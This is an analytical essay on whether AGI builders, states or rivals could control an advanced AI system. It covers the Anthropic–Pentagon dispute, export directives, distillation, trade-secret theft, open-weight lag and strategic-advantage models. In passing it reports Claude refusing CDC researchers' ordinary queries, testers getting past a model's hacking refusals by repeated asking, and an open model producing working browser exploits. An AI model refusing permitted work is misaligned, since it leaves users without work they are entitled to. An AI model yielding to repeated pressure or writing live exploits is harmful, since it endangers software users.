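In 2026 the American government used or threatened several of these tools against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon's work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

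Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

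Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so on a literal reading he had ordered them to cut Anthropic off from the computers it uses to train and run Claude. A government that could do this would not need to seize a laboratory to control it.

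The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and rested on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each statute in a different court, and the courts reached different results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The statute at issue, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand, and that the statute did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

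The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied section 4713 of title 41, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent, as the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

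The two courts also saw the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't view the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The Washington majority thought this didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic could train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks. It relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

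Both rulings can be in force because they concern different statutes. The California injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

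For a team with a short lead, the timing of a court ruling matters as much as the result. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, by which time the example laboratory's rival would have had its own AGI for nearly two months. On 8 April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to intervene if officials told them an AGI was at stake.

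### The directive of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department acted faster than the Pentagon, and no court was involved. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the department issued an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time.

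The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was as small as Anthropic claimed.

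According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such a directive can also cut off part of a team. If 300 of the example laboratory's 1,000 employees were foreign nationals, including six of the 20 who decide about releases, the government could shut those six out of the system they run without dismissing anyone or buying shares.

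Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" after two weeks of talks. MeriTalk reports that the talks were about measures to limit misuse of the models' cybersecurity abilities. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. It had been offline for 19 days, about a sixth of a four-month lead.

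OpenAI faced a similar restriction, but without a formal order. The White House asked it to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

### A public stake in OpenAI

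OpenAI itself has suggested making the government a shareholder. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*, and Trump confirmed in June 2026 that they were discussing it. Under the version the Financial Times reported on 2 July, OpenAI and other leading American AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to a public fund modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

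In early July the two sides were still in early talks and had not settled any terms. Other companies had not said whether they would join, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Ziady notes that the government had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, so the idea of a government stake in a technology company was no longer unusual.

A 5% holding would give the government very little power as a shareholder. Amazon and Google have nearly three times as much of Anthropic and can't choose its users. The stake could also make the government less willing to use its other powers, because taking a model offline would reduce the value of its shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries about this conflict of interest. He wants a separate fund to hold any such shares, with limited or no voting rights, so that the officials who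 regulate AI companies or buy from them don't also hold shares in them.

Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but that nationalisation in a looser sense has already begun through ownership stakes, procurement, export controls and subsidies. These measures can affect a team in very different ways. A passive public fund would take some of OpenAI's profits without controlling its decisions, whereas the June directive took no equity from Anthropic's shareholders but removed the company's most important product from the market.

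### From stopping a model to directing it

In June the Commerce Department forced two models offline for all customers and then allowed one back for selected users. It did not gain the right to give either model a task. Even if officials had kept Fable 5 offline for a year, they would still have had no system of their own.

The Pentagon wanted to decide what Claude could be used for, but Anthropic did not agree. The Pentagon did have access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on systems that Anthropic could neither see into nor switch off. In practice, officials could already give that version any task it would perform, and the usage policy restrained them only as a contract does. They could not make Anthropic train a version that would do more, or make it supply the next version. A state in that position can direct the system it has, within the limits of the system's training,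 until a better one makes that system obsolete.

To go further, the state would need weights it could modify, enough compute, and people who could retrain the model without ruining it. It could take the weights and compute by force, but retraining would require the team's cooperation or a substitute for it, unless the AGI could do that work itself.

A government that can stop a system can still use that power to bargain for a say in its use. The laboratory loses revenue and part of its lead each week the system is offline, and officials can order it offline again. Anthropic kept its two restrictions in February despite a threat to much of its business, but a company with less money or weaker convictions might have dropped them.

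In February, the government also had the easier option of buying from another company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If the example laboratory had the only AGI, the government would have to wait four months to buy the rival's. It might well wait if it wanted the system for office work, but would be much less likely to if it expected a war before then.

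## The case that the technology spreads beyond anyone's control

Capture is worthwhile only while few organisations have the technology. People who expect the technology to spread argue that an AGI will consist of ideas and software, which cost almost nothing to copy, so no team, sponsor or state can keep it to itself for long.

Bergal based her 2020 version of the argument on how machine learning was progressing at the time. Large organisations made most of the advances, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret from a well-funded opponent, who might extort information from researchers.

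Bergal feared an extreme case in which very many people can build dangerous AGI. This becomes more likely if individuals can soon afford much more compute and if unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI. If every system obeys its holder, the difficulty of building a safe one matters less, but some of the many holders will want to do harm. She also describes a case in which the first AGI is safe but can't protect the world from unsafe ones that appear soon afterwards, so the first team would control very little beyond its own system.

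*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues against the expectation that one company will build AGI, stay ahead through scale and let everyone else use it on the company's terms. Grogan argues that this expectation assumes large training runs give a lasting advantage, their cost keeps rivals out, and governments won't intervene. It also assumes that general intelligence must come from one large model, although cheaper models combined with search and other tools may do as well. He thinks all four assumptions have failed. His main evidence is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million.

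That figure covers only the final training run of the model underlying R1, not salaries, earlier experiments or the cost of the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, still finds open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones, though Grogan also claims they have caught up. His argument that a high price doesn't keep competitors out for long is stronger.

He considers encryption the closest precedent. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case, and the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000. PGP needed only a personal computer, whereas an atomic bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which helps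 explain why the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American one even with spies inside the project. An AGI would fall somewhere between the two, since anyone can copy the file but not everyone has the machines to run it.

### How a capability gets out

Independent discovery is the hardest kind of spread to prevent, because no one has to leak or steal anything. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company hid the full reasoning from users and didn't publish the training method. Ten weeks later DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining how it worked. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published its own version the same day, so OpenAI's method had stayed exclusive for about four months. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on its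 outputs, so the discovery may not have been wholly independent. Both Chinese teams also knew from o1 that the approach worked, so they didn't risk spending months on a dead end.

Some followers are good at building models, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives as the simplest explanation of how the Chinese company Z.ai keeps up with much larger American rivals. The university group behind Z.ai's models released the first one in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT.

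In June 2017 eight Google researchers published one of the most valuable ideas in the field, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. A year later OpenAI had built the first GPT on it, and a descendant of that model, ChatGPT, alarmed Google into merging its AI groups. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives one reason why companies publish such work. Researchers, especially the ablest young ones, want a reputation outside their employer, so a company that forbids publication may fail to hire them. The leading American developers now reveal much less about their best models, but DeepSeek still publishes detailed reports. One describes a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) at each step, which greatly reduces the compute it needs.

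Staff who change employers take their know-how with them. Jonathan Ross helped start Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip designed for AI, and then left to found the chip company Groq. Grogan recounts that in December 2025 Ross and Groq's president joined Nvidia in a deal that also gave Nvidia a licence to Groq's technology. CNBC put the deal's value at about $20 billion, which neither company has confirmed. Anthropic's founders likewise led much of the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to start a competitor. They took no copy of OpenAI's system, and their company released the first Claude about two years after they left.

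Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, unlawfully uploaded confidential files to a personal account. They covered Google's AI chips, called TPUs, the network hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge to make it seem that Ding was in the office while he was in China.

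In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected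 with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding took plans for machines, not a finished model, so anyone who used them would still have needed chips, money and engineers. The slow detection and punishment are more worrying. He uploaded files for almost a year and was sentenced more than four years after the first upload. The prospect of prison may deter an engineer who wants to stay in the United States, but prosecution that slow could not have protected a four-month lead.

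A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account, few enough for each to pass for an ordinary customer. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of Congress in the same month. Both companies have a commercial interest in portraying their rivals as copyists, and outsiders cannot check the account records. But the method does work, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

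The example laboratory could prevent distillation by letting nobody outside use its AGI, but then it would earn nothing from the system. Once it sells access, any customer may be using the AGI's outputs to train a model of their own.

The last channel is deliberate release. Z.ai hesitated before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and held back the weights while it did further safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on the cyber ranking in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch researchers then gave it public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model used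 the fixes to work out how to attack browsers that lacked them, and produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can never again monitor users, ban some of them or repair safeguards, because all three depend on controlling access to the model. AISI's testers found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

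Companies that release weights usually keep the weights of a better model private. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and two days later it began selling GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index for comparing models, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and the larger open model scored 140.8.

### How far behind the copies are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models in the world between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an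 open model as having caught up with an older model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That test is generous, because its 5% rule can count an open model as level with newer models that scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5, from August 2025, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it appeared. When Epoch required an open model to score higher outright, the average delay rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

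Open-weight models may be further behind closed ones than Epoch's estimate suggests. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't rank a model that few people have tested. Epoch had found an average delay of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on this measure open-weight models have not been catching up.

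AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and others requiring an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model had to break into a simulated company network on its own. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

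AISI warns that nobody can infer the delay in other capabilities from these results. Epoch's figures support the warning, since the general delay grew slightly while AISI's cyber delay shrank. Measurements of the same skill can also differ. Epoch put the cyber delay at six to seven months in October, using GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI also declined to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

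AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing attacks on software. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may explain the gap. A distilled model may learn little about subjects on which the original refuses to answer, and American developers block many requests for working attacks. If that is the reason, restrictions on customers also slow down developers who copy the models.

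If an AGI followed the general pattern, a free version would appear roughly when the example laboratory's rival finished its own, or a couple of months later. But the delays were measured almost entirely on models that companies were already selling. A laboratory that kept its AGI secret would give followers no outputs to train on and no proof that AGI was possible, so it might well stay ahead longer.

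### What it costs to catch up

Someone who can't get the weights has to train a model of the same ability, and that becomes cheaper as methods and chips improve. Suppose training such a model costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by a factor of $f$ each year. The cost reaches $10 million after $\ln 100 / \ln f$ years. Published estimates of $f$ include 3, 6 and 16, which give about 4.2, 2.6 and 1.7 years.

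| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after four months | Cost after one year | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $693 million | $333 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | $550 million | $167 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | $397 million | $63 million | 1.7 years |

Even if costs fell at the fastest rate, a newcomer who started when the example laboratory's lead ran out would need almost $400 million, so falling costs would not spread the technology far during those four months. They would matter over the following years, because many ordinary companies, universities and criminal organisations could raise $10 million.

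The estimates cover only the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which leaves out much of what a newcomer has to pay for. Failed experiments can cost more than the final training run. Engineers who know how to carry out a training run are expensive, and some data is not for sale. American export controls also stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips. A newcomer benefits from the lower cost only if the better methods behind it are public or easy to rediscover. If leading developers stopped publishing, the cost could keep falling for them and stay high for everyone else.

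The estimates are also too cautious because they leave out distillation, which lets a follower skip part of the research, and the possibility that AGI systems will do the research. If they did and their improvements leaked, costs could fall much faster than sixteenfold a year.

### What a late copy is good for

By the time followers match a system, its developers have built a better one. A capability that costs $1 billion to develop costs $333 million a year later, but leading developers have recently raised their effective compute about fifteenfold each year. A country that wanted to use AGI to win a war might gain little from a copy of last year's model if its enemy had this year's. The argument that AGI will spread beyond anyone's control is therefore weak wherever the best system beats all the others.

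The case is much stronger where a certain level of ability is enough to do harm. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked even though it was more than half a year behind the closed models, because the browsers were no better defended than before. AISI sees the delay as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses using the best closed models. Whether a year-old AGI is dangerous will depend on how much of that work they finish. They can repair a browser in days, but weaknesses in hospital equipment could remain much longer, since a hospital may run the same equipment for 20 years.

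A holder also needs enough compute to use the copy. AISI estimates that one long attempt at breaking into its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. A criminal gang could make 100 such attempts a day for $4,600. Making 100,000 a day would cost $4.6 million, or about $1.7 billion a year, and the chips would be hard to find. An organisation that managed it could do a thousand times as much work as the gang with the same weights. The need for compute limits what individuals could achieve with a leaked AGI, but the limit loosens with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best systems' performance within a year.

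Naudé and Dimitri (2019) conclude in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* that only the most competitive teams will take part in the race, and that their number is unlikely ever to be very large because AGI is so difficult. They model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team spends money on research and only the winner gets the prize. In a simplified example, the prize is worth $100 billion, entry costs $10 billion and all teams are equally good. Each of $n$ teams can then expect to win $100/n$ billion dollars, so with more than ten teams, each would lose money on average. If some teams are better than others, the weaker ones give up sooner.

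This argument is persuasive about who builds the first AGI, and it fits the record so far, in which a handful of companies lead. It applies less well once the first AGI exists. A company that trains an equivalent system two years later isn't trying to be first, and it may spend a fraction of the original cost on something it can sell at a profit. Someone who downloads published weights isn't competing at all. Naudé and Dimitri also find that a partial prize for an intermediate result makes it more likely that some team will find the dominant AGI. Companies already earn such prizes from today's models, and the income funds their next attempt.

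### What sharing does to speed and to power

A team deciding whether to publish its methods or weights might ask whether publishing would bring the next system sooner, and who would end up with power. Bostrom treated these as separate questions in 2017 and thought the effect on speed mattered less. Sharing lets more people use existing methods and saves them from repeating each other's work, but it can also make inventions less profitable, which leaves less money for research. He guessed that a single developer becoming more open would probably speed up progress, but only modestly.

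Openness would have a larger effect on power. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them can field a system close to the best. That makes it less likely that one small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI. But compute goes to those who can pay for it, and governments can control it fairly easily, so on this account openness would shift influence from whoever made the breakthrough to people and institutions that were already rich or powerful. Grogan argues that a government that holds a model's weights can run it on sealed networks and retrain it on secret data, regardless of the supplier's usage policy. The Pentagon could do this with OpenAI's open models without asking anyone, though they are weaker than the systems on sale.

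Bostrom's conclusion reverses if compute is plentiful and only one idea is missing. When research is closed, each group must make every discovery itself, which favours large organisations. If the rest of the knowledge is public, a small group may find the last piece and win. Openness would then increase the chance that a few people capture everything. The enormous sums developers spend on chips suggest that compute is currently the tighter constraint, but an AGI could change that by finding ways to do the same work with far less compute.

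What a team shares also affects how likely a state is to take control of its system. If the team announces how capable the system is, a government can tell when and where to intervene. Intervention is less useful if the team has published its code and science, because the work is then going on in many places and there is less to seize. A team that feared nationalisation more than misuse would therefore have a reason to publish its methods and keep quiet about its results, which is the opposite of what most companies do.

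As the technology spreads, developers lose the option of waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If competitors are less than six months behind, as the example laboratory's rival is, the developer loses its lead by doing that work. With enough competitors, at least one will probably skip the safety work.

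## The case that the builders hold it alone for a short time

A developer six months ahead of everyone else would be the only one able to use the system during that time. People who expect the builders to matter think a few months might decide a great deal, because an AGI could do years of research in that time and its holders could act on the results before anyone else could stop them. They don't claim that the builders could keep an AGI to themselves forever.

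### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom gave the most ambitious version of this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns only ability, so a team could have the advantage and decline to use it, or have it without realising it.

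Bostrom thought the outcome would depend mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If the transition takes a week, the first project will probably finish it before the second one starts. If it takes 20 years, many projects will go through it at the same time and copy each other. The example laboratory's four-month lead would be more than enough if the transition took a week, but would make little difference if it took 20 years.

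Being first with an ordinary invention rarely brings lasting power. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but barely changed the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to be an exception, and he compares its military value with that of nuclear weapons.

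### A winner without a sudden jump

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could gain such an advantage. He accepted what many people who thought about AGI expected by then, which was something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. People who expected this often concluded that no single project could dominate, because it would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

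Kokotajlo drew first on military history, in which the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when steamships had iron hulls, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If history ran 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years would be worth as much as those 30 years. If it ran 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months, would be worth as much. The example laboratory's four months is slightly longer than that.

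Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else. In his model, each project can publish an invention or keep it private, and every project can use what the others publish. The project with the most private inventions therefore has the most to work with. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would be much the same as before. He also thought investors would wait for their money, as Google had done for years with DeepMind.

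The 30-year comparison is between great powers, which already have armies, steelworks and fuel. A company with 1,000 employees has none of these, so it would need a much longer lead or a state behind it. Better weapons also don't decide every war. The United States had equipment roughly 30 years ahead of the Taliban's and still failed to keep the government it wanted in Afghanistan. Kokotajlo also seems to overstate the value of shorter leads. He equated six months in the new era with 15 to 150 years of the old one, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years.

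A few months later he found a more serious mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 40 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 a month, so it is four months behind. If both now gain 100 ideas a month, mostly from public research, the leader may still have 40 extra ideas, but the follower is only 12 days behind.

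Kokotajlo compared the two projects to cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows while the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks. Faster progress therefore works against the leader unless the leader makes a large share of that progress itself and keeps the results private. He still thought a decisive lead was possible, but he no longer thought that gradual progress tended to produce one.

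### What four months are worth

Suppose the example laboratory is $L$ months ahead, AGI speeds up its research by a factor of $s$, and copying speeds up by a factor of $c$. Copying here includes every way of catching up, such as theft, distillation and independent discovery. By the same reasoning, the laboratory's lead is worth $L \times s / c$ months of progress at the old rate. The numbers below are illustrative, not a forecast.

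| Research speed | Copying speed | Lead on the calendar | Worth at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 10 | 12 days | 4 months |

In the third row, the rival still reaches AGI four months after the laboratory, but by then the laboratory has done the equivalent of more than three years' research. In the fourth row, the laboratory's research is just as fast, but followers catch up so quickly that it gains no more than it would have without the speed-up.

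The truth is probably somewhere between those two rows. A rival that is nearly as advanced will have the help of an AI that is nearly as good, so it should work out other people's methods faster than it does now. But a laboratory whose AGI does the research can show the results to fewer people, so fewer could leak them. If copying became three times as fast, the lead would be worth about 13 months.

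Faster research also doesn't speed up chip production. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate the gain from better algorithms alone at about threefold a year. At that rate, the gain is a factor of 1.4 over four months and about 39 over 40 months. A rival might find 1.4 times as much compute to make up for worse algorithms, but it is very unlikely to find 39 times as much. This assumes that good ideas don't become harder to find, though they probably would after three years' worth of discoveries.

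None of this amounts to the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo took from history as the standard. To match it, a team with a four-month lead would need research to go about 90 times faster, in other fields as well as AI. The team would also have to turn the results into weapons or something else that other countries couldn't resist.

### When an economic lead grows

In the table, the lead stays at four months or shrinks. It could also grow if a leader used what it earned from its system to get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models when this would happen. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have.

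The gaps in AI quality and use usually close on their own, because ideas spread and markets fill up. But each gap also tends to widen the other. Using AI widely gives a country experience that helps it improve the technology, at a rate Sytsma calls $\beta$, and better AI leads to wider use, at a rate $\rho$. With plenty of hardware, the lead grows if $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$, where $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use change on their own. Both rates are negative when the gaps are closing.

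In one of his examples, $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year. Since $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ is greater than $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, the leader pulls away even though its knowledge spreads quickly. In another, $\beta$ is 0.05, $\rho$ is 0.1 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year, so the follower catches up.

Scarce hardware may not help the follower, because a leader with a higher income can buy more chips, use them to improve its AI and earn still more. The lead grows fastest in an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up its own improvement. In the model, that makes $\lambda_x$ positive, so the gap in quality widens on its own.

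Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about 20% of them, whether the leader's head start lasted three months or 24 months. A longer head start mainly made the eventual gap larger. When investors responded quickly, the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month head start.

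The 80% figure depends on the range Sytsma chose for $\lambda_x$, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that a lead will grow. Sytsma drew the values evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. In the runs where the lead grew but didn't reach a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

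These results suggest that what the example laboratory can do with its income may matter more than whether its lead is four months or six. But the simulations model whole economies, and even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop. The laboratory's country could keep its economic lead for decades after the laboratory had lost control of the system.

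### How much of the lead a team can use

The 20 people who decide about releases hold the AGI alone until a rival matches it, a copy escapes, the sponsor steps in or the team splits. Only the earliest of these matters. They also need time to carry out whatever they decide to do. If $A$ is that time, the usable period is

$$U = \min(T_{\text{rival}},\ T_{\text{copy}},\ T_{\text{sponsor}},\ T_{\text{split}}) - A$$

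Suppose the rival needs four months to catch up, a copy would escape after nine, the team would split after six, and the sponsor would invoke its contract after two. If the 20 need one month to act, they have one month to spare. Extending their lead over the rival to a year would gain them nothing, because the sponsor would still invoke its contract after two months. A binding promise from the sponsor to wait a year would triple their spare time to three months, because the first limit would then be the rival catching up after four.

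The 20 won't know these dates beforehand. Suppose the rival is certain to arrive after four months, and that a leak, a takeover by the sponsor and a split each have a one in ten chance of happening in any month. If the three risks are independent, the team has a $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, chance of keeping the system to itself for all four months. The team would therefore be unwise to choose a plan that needs all four.

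How long a team needs depends on what it plans to do. It could publish the weights in an afternoon and might sign an agreement with other laboratories in a few weeks. Getting hospitals to repair their software, with the AGI's help, could take a year or more. Building weapons or factories takes longer still, and an AGI can speed up the design much more than the construction. If a team's plan takes six months and its sponsor takes over after two, the team will have held the AGI alone without getting any use out of it.

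### The American nuclear monopoly

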